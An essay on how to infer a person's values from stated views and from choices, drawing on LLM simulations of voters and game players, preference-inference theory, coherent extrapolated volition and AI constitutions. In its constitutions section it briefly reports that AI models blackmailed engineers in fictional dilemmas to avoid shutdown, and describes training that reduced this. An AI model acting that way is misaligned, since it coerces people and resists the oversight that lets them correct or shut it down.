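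Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation gives each voting member of the rate-setting committee a persona based on biography, policy leanings and recent speeches. But they set the threshold for dissent so that simulated members would dissent about as often as real ones have, so the dissent rate is an input to the simulation. They did not test whether the right members dissented. Letting the simulated members talk to each other made them agree more but did not make the forecasts more accurate. The underlying model may also have relied on memory, since it could recall 97 per cent of the rate decisions when asked directly, although errors were about the same for the 22 meetings after its training data ended. An early version predicted a cut in April 2026 and a rise in June, but the committee held rates both times.

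Seok and colleagues did compare individuals. Their simulated committee got six of eight decisions right, but the match between simulated and real members ranged from 37.5 per cent to 87.5 per cent. A majority vote can be right even when several members are wrong. Leaving out Janet Yellen, who chaired only the January meeting, 26 of 39 individual votes matched. Four of those 39 votes were cast by a simulated William Dudley at meetings held after the real Dudley retired in June 2018.

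All the real votes in that comparison were unanimous, so there were no differences between members for a model to predict. The real members may well have disagreed before they voted. University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes pervasive disagreement within the committee despite its public unity, and notes that the final decision has historically followed the chair's preference much more closely than any other member's. A simulated official who votes against the majority could therefore match the real official's opinion and still get his vote wrong.

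### Votes that contradict the voter's own words

On most votes, a good model and a bad one make the same prediction. When a senator praises a bill, her party supports it, and she votes for it, a model could predict her vote correctly by copying her speeches, knowing her party or understanding her priorities. The votes that distinguish these models are those she cast against her own stated position, her party's position or both.

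| Her words | Her party | Her vote | What a correct prediction would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | Against | For | The model did more than follow the party line |
| For | Against | Against | The model did more than copy her words, but may only have known her party |
| For | For | Against | The model found something that neither her words nor her party made obvious |

A researcher would collect what each member had said about a bill before the vote, and have people who didn't know the result judge whether each statement suggested a vote for or against it. The model would receive only the statements, with names and parties removed. A second version with the party added would show how much the label affected the model's predictions, and a third with no information about the member would show what the model predicts by default.

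The researcher would also need votes that matched what the member had said, because otherwise a model that always predicted a reversal would get a perfect score. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 votes contradict the member's earlier statements. A model that never predicts a reversal is right 95 per cent of the time. Another model predicts 50 reversals and is right about 20 of them, so it wrongly flags 30 votes and misses 30 real reversals. Its accuracy is only 94 per cent, but a vote it flags is eight times as likely as the average vote to be a reversal. The better measure than accuracy is whether the model gives a higher probability of reversal to real reversals than to similar votes on which members kept their word.

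Some contradictions would have innocent explanations. The bill may have changed after the speech, or leaders may have attached it to something the member disliked. A vote can also be another kind of statement. Helm and colleagues point out that Republicans couldn't have stopped the American Rescue Plan, a 2021 Democratic spending bill, so voting against it could show loyalty to their party without blocking the policy. Close votes would be better evidence of operative values, because a member who breaks her word on one may decide the outcome.

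No published study appears to have run this test. Helm and colleagues' flip score concerns votes against the party, and they did not compare votes with what the same member had said about the bill. The Federal Reserve's records would allow an unusually detailed version, because its meeting transcripts, which are published after five years, show what officials told each other as well as how they voted. A researcher could see whether a model built from an official's speeches predicts his remarks in meetings, his vote, or neither. But models have probably read about those old decisions. Legislatures hold new votes all the time, so a researcher could avoid this problem by collecting statements now, publishing the model's predictions and waiting for the vote.

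## Models built from records of choices

If the engineer could obtain the manager's promotion record, the engineer could train a model directly on her conduct without having to work out how her words relate to it. Several groups have built models from experiments that record what people chose. These models reproduce a population's behavior well but are much worse at predicting individuals. Even correct predictions of all a person's choices would not establish what that person was trying to achieve.

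### Profiles drawn from paid games

*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses records of three kinds of game played for money. The first is a public goods game with several rounds, in which players can sometimes chat with, reward or punish one another. In the second, three players trade chips without knowing what the chips are worth to the others. The third is a set of variations on the 11–20 game, in which two players each ask for a sum between 11 and 20 and receive it, plus a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other.

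The researchers first listed 57 behavioural features that earlier studies suggested might matter. A language model then read each person's record, which contained actions and, where available, chat messages and survey answers, and scored the features from 0 to 10. The model had to cite evidence for each score and leave out any feature for which the record had none. In the paper's example, a player scores 8 for withdrawing after others behave badly because she contributed 20, 20 and 18, then only 4 after two other players gave nothing.

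A second model, GPT-5-mini, then played the games using these profiles. Na and colleagues showed it one feature at a time and kept the one that brought the simulated results closest to the real ones. They then added features until no addition helped consistently, stopping at two in every game. They also compared the simulations with new people playing under new rules. In the trading game, for example, they chose the features using games with two or three types of chip and tested them on games with four.

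The table shows how closely the simulations matched the new players. A score of 0 means the simulation did no better than a crude baseline such as random play, and 100 means it came about as close as a second group of people would.

| What the simulated players received | Public goods | Trading | Money requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best of three general-purpose persona collections | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
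| One selected feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Two selected features | 59.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| Every feature the record supported | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

The best single features were withdrawing after others behave badly, proposing trades of many chips at once, and responding closely to the payoffs. Adding more features gave no clear benefit, and in the trading game the full profile was clearly worse than the single feature. But the simulator received the supporting evidence along with the feature's score, so some of the improvement may come simply from seeing what a real player contributed. Comparing the profiles with the complete records would help to settle this, but Na and colleagues did not do so.

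In the public goods game, features that described how people acted improved the simulations more consistently than features that described how they talked. All ten features that described how people contributed, or how they reacted to low contributors, helped both in the games used for selection and in the new ones. Of the six that described how people talked, only a tendency to blame others and escalate conflict helped in both. The worst of the 19 features tested was a readiness to make promises about future contributions, which made the simulations less accurate than no profile at all in both sets of games.

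This doesn't quite show that deeds are a better guide than words, because readiness to punish and readiness to reward are also deeds, and they made the simulations worse too. The researchers scored this game by how much the group earned, which depends heavily on contributions, so earlier contributions were naturally the best guide. The promise feature also measures how readily people make promises, not whether they keep them. Na and colleagues dropped a separate feature for breaking promises because the model that scored the records could not reliably tell commitments from other remarks.

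### A population is easier to predict than a person

Na and colleagues tested their profiles on people other than those who supplied them. The results therefore show that a collection of profiles can represent a population, but not that someone who withdrew in one game will withdraw in the next. The difference can be large. In the money-request game, the single feature reproduced the overall mix of requests well but matched many of them to the wrong payoffs. When the researchers compared requests separately under each set of payoffs, the simulation with no profile did better.

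Profiles also transferred unevenly between games. Those from the public goods and trading games improved simulations of money requests, but the best money-request feature scored −68.0 in the public goods game, far below the score with no profile. A money-request profile usually rests on one number the person chose once, so it may contain too little information to be useful in other games. The selected features also changed when the researchers used different language models, so a successful feature isn't necessarily a stable trait of the people it describes.

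The manager's promotions would be a richer record than one number, but a profile based on them would probably have the same kind of limit. It might predict whom she promotes next and still be a poor guide to how she would divide a budget.

### Centaur and its successors

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a language model fine-tuned on transcripts of psychology experiments. Each transcript contains the instructions, everything the participant saw and every response they gave. Binz, Akata and colleagues followed it with a larger collection of transcripts, Psych-201, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). Psych-201 covers 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. The experiments include gambles, economic games, moral dilemmas, memory tests and simple tasks such as judging whether "seaplane" is an English word.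 The researchers score a model by how much probability it gives to each response the person made.

Training on choices improved Centaur's predictions even on experiments it had not seen, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Training text predictors to be assistants made their predictions of people slightly worse. Across three families of open models, accuracy fell by an average of 0.11 standard deviations in models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 in models trained to reason. In one family the gap between the versions before and after this training grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. Binz and colleagues suggest that assistant training replaces human biases with correct answers, which would also help to explain why a chat model's default behavior is such a poor starting point for imitating somebody.

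They then added each participant's age, gender, nationality and education to the prompt, along with any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results, all formatted as a short interview. The effect on predictions was negligible, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

This is a demanding test, because a transcript contains the whole session. When a model predicts someone's fiftieth gamble, its input already includes the first forty-nine, so a questionnaire score can help only if it adds information that those choices don't provide. Conner and Norman's reviews found that people's attitudes and intentions also predict much less once researchers account for past behaviour. Many of the tasks also have little to do with values. The result is good evidence that general descriptions add little to a record of recent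 choices in the same task, but weaker evidence about cases where no such record exists.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared Centaur with 19 other models on economic games, personality questionnaires and other tasks. Centaur ranked second at matching the distribution of human responses and 18th on measures of individual accuracy. Some of the individual measures, such as a set of economics contest questions, don't test imitation. But Centaur also ranked 15th and 16th on the two tasks that required predicting a particular player's choices in a game.

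One of those tasks is close to what the engineer needs. The model receives someone's choices in several games and must predict that person's first choice in another. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best model was off by 24.8 points on average. When models instead had the person's earlier rounds of the same game, the lowest error was 17.7 points. The figures come from different mixtures of games and rounds, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the uneven transfer that Na and colleagues found.

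Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned two general-purpose models on about 650,000 examples from experiments, surveys and research papers, the same three kinds of data used in Be.FM, an earlier model of human behaviour. Fine-tuning improved the match with the distribution of human responses by 46 to 63 per cent, but improved predictions about individuals by only 4 to 12 per cent. As in the ten-dollar example, a model can learn how often people share without learning which people will share.

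### When behaviour means questionnaire answers

Chiron, a model from Peking University, appears to do much better with individuals. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained and tested it on a total of 1.4 million "atomic behavioural decisions". Given part of a person's record, Chiron predicted the rest with an average accuracy of 50.4 per cent across 29 domains. Three leading general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 39.3 and 41.8 per cent.

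However, 23 of those 29 domains are questionnaires. They cover personality, attachment to partners, vocational interests and social attitudes, and in each the model is given some of a person's answers and predicts others. One example uses the person's views on family and work to predict how justifiable they say it is to cheat on taxes. The prediction counts as correct if it matches the person's answer, whether or not they actually cheat.

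The other six domains are based on people's writing. In five, the model reads posts or essays and predicts a label or questionnaire response attached to the author, such as a mental-health condition. In the sixth, software extracts statements about habits from personal blogs and hides some of them, and the model chooses each hidden statement from four options. This test assumes that a blogger who writes that she spends weekends reading does so. None of the 29 domains tests a choice with money or a promotion at stake.

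More than a fifth of the 1.4 million decisions come from virtual respondents in simulated social-science experiments, not from identifiable people. For training, Ye and colleagues edited answers generated by language models until their averages and spread matched published results. On studies excluded from training, Chiron estimated the size of experimental effects far more accurately than the general-purpose models did. The method is a sensible way to teach a model how much people vary, but it can't teach the model which choices go with which person.

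Chiron's results are therefore strong evidence that one set of self-descriptions can predict another, and that specialised training helps. They don't show whether someone's answers predict what they do. If the manager filled in half a questionnaire about leadership, Chiron might complete the other half very well but still be wrong about which deputy the manager would choose.

### Choices do not identify goals

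In Park and colleagues' public goods game, four players share a doubled pot. If a woman contributes none of her 4 dollars, at least three explanations fit her choice.

| Explanation | What she wants | What she believes about the pot | How somebody acting for her should play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | To take home as much as possible | Each dollar returns 50 cents to her | Contribute nothing |
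| Poverty | To help the group, but she needs the 4 dollars to get home | Each dollar returns 50 cents to her | Contribute nothing today, and more when she can afford it |
| Misreading the rules | To help the group | The organisers keep the money | Contribute everything |

More observations can help separate these possibilities. An experimenter could give her $400 instead of $4, or explain the rules again and see whether she changes her mind. But each test depends on an assumption about how she makes decisions. If she contributes after the explanation, she may have understood the game for the first time, or she may have felt that the experimenter disapproved of her.

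Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation removes the need for such assumptions. They describe a person with two unknowns. The *reward function*, R, assigns a value to each action in each situation and represents what she wants. The *planner*, p, is whatever turns those wants into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her *policy*, π, which specifies what she does in every possible situation:

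p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely. Even then, for any reward function R, some planner combines with it to produce exactly the observed behaviour. To prove this, let p be a planner that ignores R and always produces π.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation would not rule out absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any can be. In one, the woman wants nothing and her actions are pure reflex. In another, she is perfectly rational and her only goal is to do exactly what she does in each situation. In the third, she wants the reverse of that and always chooses the worst option by her own standards. Each program adds only a few lines to π, the full description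 of what she does in each situation. Any other explanation must also contain enough information to generate π, so none can be much shorter.

A sensible explanation would probably be longer, because it would have to specify which biases the manager has and how strongly each affects her in different circumstances. This claim isn't proven, and rests on the complexity of human bias and on how much people disagree about what counts as rational. But there is a formal proof that reversing both the goals and the planner in the sensible explanation gives the same behaviour at almost the same length. For example, a manager who wants good deputies and is fairly good at choosing them behaves exactly like one who wants bad deputies and is equally bad at getting them.

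These explanations all imply the same choices, so the differences between them don't matter for prediction. An employee who only wants to know whether the manager will punish an objection needs only π. The differences matter when someone builds a system to pursue the manager's goals for her, especially if the system is better at pursuing goals than she is. A competent system with the reversed goals would search for the worst possible deputy.

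In practice, researchers who infer goals from behaviour often assume *noisy rationality*: people usually choose what is better for them and make random mistakes. This assumption rules out the absurd explanations, but it leads researchers to interpret a repeated mistake as a preference. If the manager passes over a dozen outspoken candidates because she wrongly believes that argumentative people can't run a department, researchers will infer that she likes agreeable deputies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that models particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and infers them together with the person's preferences, but this works only for biases that the researcher thought to include.

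### Adding statements to choices

People's statements can supply some of the missing information, especially about their beliefs and circumstances. The woman who contributed nothing could say what she thinks happens to money in the pot, or mention that she has no other money for the bus. Although neither remark is about her values, each would change what her choice shows about them.

Suppose that, among people who contribute nothing, 50 per cent are selfish, 20 per cent are poor and 30 per cent have misread the rules. An experimenter asks each of them whether the pot grows. Of those who misread the rules, 80 per cent answer wrongly, compared with 20 per cent of the others. If the woman answers wrongly, the probability that she misread the rules rises from 0.30 to

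(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

If selfish players never listened to the instructions because they meant to keep the money anyway, and 80 per cent of them also answer wrongly, the same answer raises the probability to only 0.35. The choice and the statement are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from an assumption about how different kinds of people answer the question.

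The proof also covers statements, because speaking is an action and so part of the policy. A planner that reports its goals honestly and one that always misreports them can produce the same words from opposite goals. To tell them apart, an observer has to assume something that behaviour alone can't establish, such as that people usually tell the truth about their beliefs when they have no reason to lie. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They infer that people must already share some of them, because people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes.

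People's judgements of their own goals and errors are unstable, which is a problem for the obvious assumption that each person is the best judge of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. They also cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which some participants changed their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. An observer who relies on self-assessment must therefore decide which assessment to use, such as the one before the argument or the one after it.

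Building a model from records of choices also requires an assumption about how to resolve conflicts between words and deeds. Na and colleagues instructed the model that wrote their trading profiles not to let survey answers override contradictory actions. That rule is reasonable for predicting the next trade. Applied to the manager, it would let her promotion decisions override her interviews and would exclude the possibility that she values dissent but misjudges the people who offer it. Even if her past choices predict her next one, that does not settle whether they should override what she says.

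The engineer could investigate that possibility by having the manager write down, before each promotion, how well she expected each candidate to perform. The firm would later compare her forecasts with how the candidates did, including those who found similar posts elsewhere. If she expected outspoken candidates to fail and they did well, a mistaken belief would explain at least part of her record. If she expected them to do well and still passed them over, her record would look much more like a preference for people who agree with her. This method assumes that her forecasts are sincere, but she might lower them to justify a choice she had already made. To reduce that risk, a colleague could remove the names from written descriptions of the candidates' work and have her rate those.

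## Which values a system should be given

Suppose the engineer has built an interview model that predicts exactly what the manager would say about any two candidates, and a promotion model that predicts exactly which of them she would choose. Her firm now wants a system to draw up the shortlists for senior posts in her division. The interview model would include dissenters, but the promotion model would leave them out. Since both models are already accurate, more data about what she has said and done won't help the firm choose between them, and it has to decide what the system is for.

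### The case for operative values

Economists usually assume that the preferences that explain people's choices also serve their interests. The argument is that the manager risks almost nothing by praising dissent in an interview, while choosing a deputy commits her to years of working with that person, so she has a reason to choose carefully. She also knows more about her own wants and circumstances than any outsider. If so, anyone who overrides her choices will probably serve her worse than she serves herself.

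Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, accept that choices show what people want in simple cases, such as when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. But choices also reflect confusion, inattention and impatience. They list five signs that a choice may not match a person's true interests: the person passively accepted a default, the options were complicated, the person had little experience of them, someone marketed them to the person, or the benefits and drawbacks came at different times.

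Defaults alone can greatly change what people choose. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for a retirement plan, between 25 and 43 per cent had joined after six months. When the same companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, between 86 and 96 per cent were in the plan. What employees wanted for their retirement can't have differed that much, so at least one set of figures is a poor measure of it.

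Timing can give one person two contradictory preferences. In an example from Beshears and colleagues, an investment costs 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. The person gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. When she plans ahead, both cost and benefit lie in the future, and the investment looks worthwhile:

−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1

When the moment comes, the cost is immediate and counts in full:

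−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

She therefore plans to invest and then doesn't. An observer who wants to respect her choices has to decide whether to respect her plan or her later refusal. The manager may likewise plan to appoint an outspoken deputy and then not do it, since the arguments would start right away and any better decisions would come later.

Her promotions don't show every warning sign, since she made them actively and over many years. Beshears and colleagues give extra weight to the choices of experienced people, because people learn from their mistakes. For example, new credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones. But the manager can't learn this way, because she never sees how the candidates she passed over would have done in the job. The argument from cost is also weaker than it looks, because those candidates bear much of the cost, and her willingness to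 impose it on them doesn't show how much the preference is worth to her.

Another defence of operative values is that they show what a person is really like. In *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people claim high motives when lower ones would explain their behaviour better. He compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department, and advises people to accept that their motives are less ideal than they wish.

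Scott Alexander examines a similar view in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), using the case of a man who loses his family because he drinks. The sympathetic account is that he really wants to stop but an unconscious force takes over his actions. The cynical account is that he really wants to drink and his conscious mind produces the regret that other people expect. Alexander points out that in both accounts the unconscious mind controls what the man does and the conscious mind controls what he says. The accounts differ only in which preference counts as real, so no record of his drinking could show which is right. Choosing either one is a moral judgment, and Alexander sides with the conscious mind because it can reason and respond to morality.

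### The case for espoused values

People sometimes fail to act on their values. According to figures that Beshears and colleagues cite, 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41 per cent had stopped for at least a day in the past year but had not managed to quit. A system that learned smokers' values from their purchases would keep ordering cigarettes for them. Beshears and colleagues conclude that people's statements deserve some weight. Both statements and behaviour can be for show, but a researcher can ask for a preference when no choice is available. Four hours before dinner, for example, a diner can say how many courses she means to eat without a dessert tray in front of her.

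Stated values also give other people a standard to appeal to. An engineer who loses a promotion can quote the manager's interviews back to her, but not a priority she has never stated. Schaefer, in *The function of hypocrisy norms*, observes that people condemn a mismatch between words and actions even when they would object to neither on its own. The paper explains this with a model in which the norm against hypocrisy helps people tell who will cooperate, presumably because it penalizes those who profess principles they don't intend to follow. If a system follows published principles, the people it affects can likewise check its decisions against them.

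The idea of a lapse is not enough to support the whole argument, though. A smoker who stops for a week has made some effort to do what he says he wants, while the manager has made no visible effort. If every contrary choice counts as a lapse, conduct could never show that a stated value was empty.

People also care about more than they can defend in public. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a designer who copies only the ten best-sounding of the hundreds of components that make up human motivation. An AI built on those ten would disregard the rest and might, for example, keep people safe at the cost of their liberty. Similarly, the manager never mentions finishing work on time or treating junior staff decently in her interviews, because no journalist asks and she takes both for granted. A system that treated her interviews as a complete list of her values could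 promote a man who argues about everything but never finishes his work.

### The case for endorsed values

People can be wrong about their values in what they say and in what they do. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky describes Bob, who believes that his considered principles lead him to oppose abortion, when in fact his opposition is left over from a Christian upbringing whose influence he now rejects. Errors in conduct are at least as easy to find. Many employees put their retirement savings into their own employer's shares, and workers in one survey rated such shares as less risky than a diversified fund. Bob and the employees would probably want to change if they learned the facts. A system that anticipated the change would be correcting them by their own standards, which is the main argument for giving a system endorsed values.

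Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gave an influential account of what it is to stand by a desire. Besides wanting things, people have *second-order desires*, which are desires about what to want. One addict may be content with his craving while another wishes it didn't move him. The two may take the same drug equally often, so counting doses wouldn't tell them apart, and the manager could likewise resemble either addict.

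Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is only another desire, and that being about a desire gives it no special authority. The manager may wish she enjoyed argument only because business magazines admire leaders who do, and she may have thought about that wish less than about most of her other desires.

Yudkowsky suggests that a very powerful AI should work out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would act on these wishes where they agree. The proposal goes well beyond asking people what they want to want. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so someone who wants to help Fred should not simply hand him box A.

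In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts other people. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that this is a rationalisation and that he hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. This seems right, but it gives an ideal that Fred professes priority over the motive he is about to act on.

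### Does idealisation preserve hypocrisy?

Someone who shares Hanson's view of the mind will suspect that Fred's ideal is just publicity. Wei Dai makes the problem precise with an imaginary agent in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009). The agent has an unconscious part that wants health, sex, status and power, and a conscious part that controls speech and action. The unconscious part can't act directly, but can reward or punish the conscious part and rewrite its goals. It might give the conscious part a love of mathematics when mathematicians have status, then replace it with an interest in charity. The agent can honestly say that it wants power only to help people, but the wish to help often fades once its power is secure.

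Dai asks whose preferences an extrapolating system should extract from this agent. If the system treats the agent as a single whole, the unconscious goals look fundamental and the rest are means of achieving them. If it counts only the conscious part, the answer depends on when it extracts the preferences, because the conscious goals keep changing. It could also seek a compromise, but Dai doesn't see the rationale for one.

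The manager might be such an agent. Perhaps she came to praise dissent because doing so made her a more attractive candidate for chief executive. A system that made her more like the person she wishes she were would then keep the values she professed for publicity and remove everything that held them in check.

Replying under Hanson's post, Yudkowsky accepted that the causes of his actions might not be what he thinks they are, but said that his ideals were still the ones he chose and that, having chosen them, he has to enforce them. This is a good answer to suspicion about where ideals come from. People who start recycling to impress the neighbours may come to care about it, and their first motive doesn't make the later one fake.

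Extrapolation doesn't help a system that can't tell whether an ideal would survive reflection. Yudkowsky's imaginary AI reads Fred's mind and can see that his wish to be free of hatred will deepen. If the wish were going to fade, the same method should discard it. A language model that has read forty interviews can't see which will happen. If an engineer asks it what the manager would want on reflection, it has plenty of evidence about her ideal and almost none about what she would give up for it. The hypocrisy objection is therefore much stronger against extrapolating from statements than against extrapolation in general.

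Yudkowsky also says that people helping a friend should extrapolate the friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree, since humans are bad at extrapolation and too fond of running other people's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Even for the AI, he wants a distant extrapolation to have more power to prevent an action than to require one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, suggests coherent extrapolated volition as a target for a project's second AI, after a first one that only carries out limited tasks.

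Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose a much more modest target. They write D(X) for what a person chooses in situation X and D\*(X) for what she would choose after carefully considering all the information available at the time. Her error is

ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X)

Respecting every choice assumes that the error ε is close to zero. Changing a default to make people save more assumes that everyone errs in the same direction. Ludwig and colleagues want software that helps each person reduce her own error, whatever its direction. They also suggest testing whether users change their minds when given extra information and suggestions. People who have already reached their considered judgement should change less, but so should people who are merely stubborn, which is a weakness of the test.

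### Objections to starting from preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) question the assumption that an AI system should satisfy anybody's preferences, however well informed. They argue that a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values can't be traded off on a single scale. They would instead align a system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected could agree on.

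This fits promotions fairly well. The firm let the manager choose deputies so that the division would have good ones, and the candidates are owed fair treatment whatever she prefers. A shortlisting system should therefore put good deputies and fair treatment first, and follow her taste only in matters that the firm has left to her. But someone still has to state the standards. A committee that writes them will produce another set of statements, and its members may be no better than the manager at describing how they judge people.

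### Different uses need different targets

A newspaper that wants to predict how a senator will vote needs a model of her operative values and the pressures on her. A model that follows the values she espouses will be wrong whenever she votes against them. Nobody has to approve of the priorities the model uses, because it only predicts her votes and doesn't act on her behalf.

When a patient is unconscious, someone must decide for him, and doctors and relatives commonly try to choose as he would have. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) proposes helping them with a language model adapted to the patient's own writings and records. Neither his conduct nor his remarks are enough to settle the decision. A man who skipped his heart pills for ten years may have been forgetful, and skipping them doesn't mean he would refuse resuscitation.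 If he once said over dinner that he would hate to live on a ventilator, he may have been picturing ten years on it rather than ten days. The right target is what he would choose if he understood his present condition. That is an endorsed value, but nobody can ask him to confirm it.

Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, criticise describing such systems as psychological twins. On the least demanding reading of "twin", they say, the system only has to produce answers that the person or his acquaintances would recognise as his. They argue that current systems don't meet even that standard, and warn that calling them twins encourages misplaced trust from patients and families. Meeting the standard wouldn't be enough, because an answer could sound like the patient and still recommend the wrong treatment.

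Testing the predictor is also difficult. Researchers can ask healthy people what they would want and check the predictions against their replies, but this only tests how well it predicts hypothetical choices by people who have never been that ill. A family could reasonably use a prediction as one more piece of evidence, particularly if it comes with a passage from the patient's own writing that they can read. It should count for less when the decision is irreversible, as it may be when doctors withhold a treatment that they could have started and later stopped.

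People who take part in a public consultation have a right to speak for themselves, so a representative should begin with what they say. An agent that told the meeting, "She asks for strict privacy rules, but she never reads them herself", would betray her even if it was right. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) built AI representatives that begin with people's stated views. An agent interviews a person about an AI policy question and then argues for her views in a discussion with other agents, while another model drafts the policy.

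In the main experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 746 Americans helped to divide a budget among four priorities in three ways. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, sent an agent to speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. When they compared the three processes directly on a ten-point scale, they rated joining the discussion 7.6, sending an agent 6.9 and using the single AI 6.1. The researchers report that sending an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part in person, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent comes from a questionnaire given after each process. On the ten-point scale, sending an agent closed only a little over half of the gap.

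Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, and they are good judges of that because the agents were supposed to convey their stated views. But people also enter discussions to find out whether they are wrong. Participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part in person and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that an absent person can't reconsider during the discussion, so the agent keeps defending the opinion that person held at the interview.

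An agent's influence also depended on factors unrelated to anyone's values. In 5,947 further discussions, all among simulated people, the final budget was closer to a person's wishes if her agent was told to write at length, be less cooperative or ask for specific figures. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, and less if they ran on Mistral Large. A consultation that used such agents would need to set the message length, speaking order and model for everybody. Otherwise, people who know how to instruct an agent would get more of what they want.

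### Constitutions as stated values

A company designing an AI assistant's character can choose the values it wants instead of matching an existing person's. If it writes those values down and trains the model on them, the document is a set of espoused values by design. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models and explains the reasons for them. Anthropic says that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. The company thus acknowledges that its own product may have a say-do gap, which outsiders can look for because the document is public.

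There is some evidence that training on stated reasons changes what a model does. In earlier tests, models from several companies had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut bad behaviour to about zero on one set of fictional dilemmas in which the model itself had to act. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. According to an annotated translation of Anthropic's post, 3 million tokens of advice (tokens are the word fragments that models process) worked as well as 84 million tokens of test-like cases.

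Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer a clue to how stated reasons might work. They trained models on documents discussing a specification of the intended behaviour before the usual training on examples. Models then trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. Like a person's choices, examples of good behaviour are compatible with many different values, and the documents seem to influence which of those values a model learns.

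This is better than the human record might suggest, since many people espouse Argyris's Model II but he found few who practised it. But fictional dilemmas are a narrow test, and the improvement may not carry over to situations unlike both the training and the test. A constitution is therefore good evidence of what a company wants from its model, but much weaker evidence of what the model will do in situations it wasn't trained for.

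### A procedure for the manager's firm

The firm's shortlisting system will affect people's careers, so it should not simply copy the manager's interviews or her record. The best target is the values she endorses, within the limits the firm sets. Unlike the unconscious patient, she can answer questions about them.

The engineer first collects her statements and her choices separately, with the circumstances of each. He turns the general statements into claims about specific cases, such as "If two candidates have equal records, having opposed me in front of the board should not count against either." He runs the interview model and the promotion model on the same old shortlists from other divisions, with the names removed, and flags every shortlist where the two models' picks differ. He also runs the underlying model without any information about her, to see which picks are only its default.

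Before anyone speaks to her, he looks for innocent explanations. If the dissenters she passed over had missed more deadlines, there may be no conflict. If she had expected them to fail and similar people did well elsewhere, someone should tell her that those people did well.

An outsider should then show her a sample of the flagged shortlists and ask which choice she stands by in each case, without suggesting that one answer is the honest one. The engineer is poorly placed to do this because he works for her and has every reason to be tactful. A few weeks later, the outsider asks again, with the cases in a different order and the best arguments against her earlier answers. This borrows the test that Ludwig and colleagues suggest.

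| What she says | What the system does |
|---|---|
| She stands by her interviews | Gives no weight to past opposition, and treats her record as a mistake |
| She stands by her promotions | Favours candidates who support the team, if the firm allows that criterion and tells applicants about it |
| She wants argument in private but not in front of clients | Replaces both earlier rules with this one |
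| Her answer changes when the outsider asks again | Makes no recommendation and passes the case to a panel |

The last row follows recommendations from two very different sources. If an AI finds a person's wishes too inconsistent, Yudkowsky wants it to leave the problem pending instead of guessing. Beshears and colleagues would let governments advise people only when several measures of those people's interests agree, and even then without obliging anyone to follow the advice.

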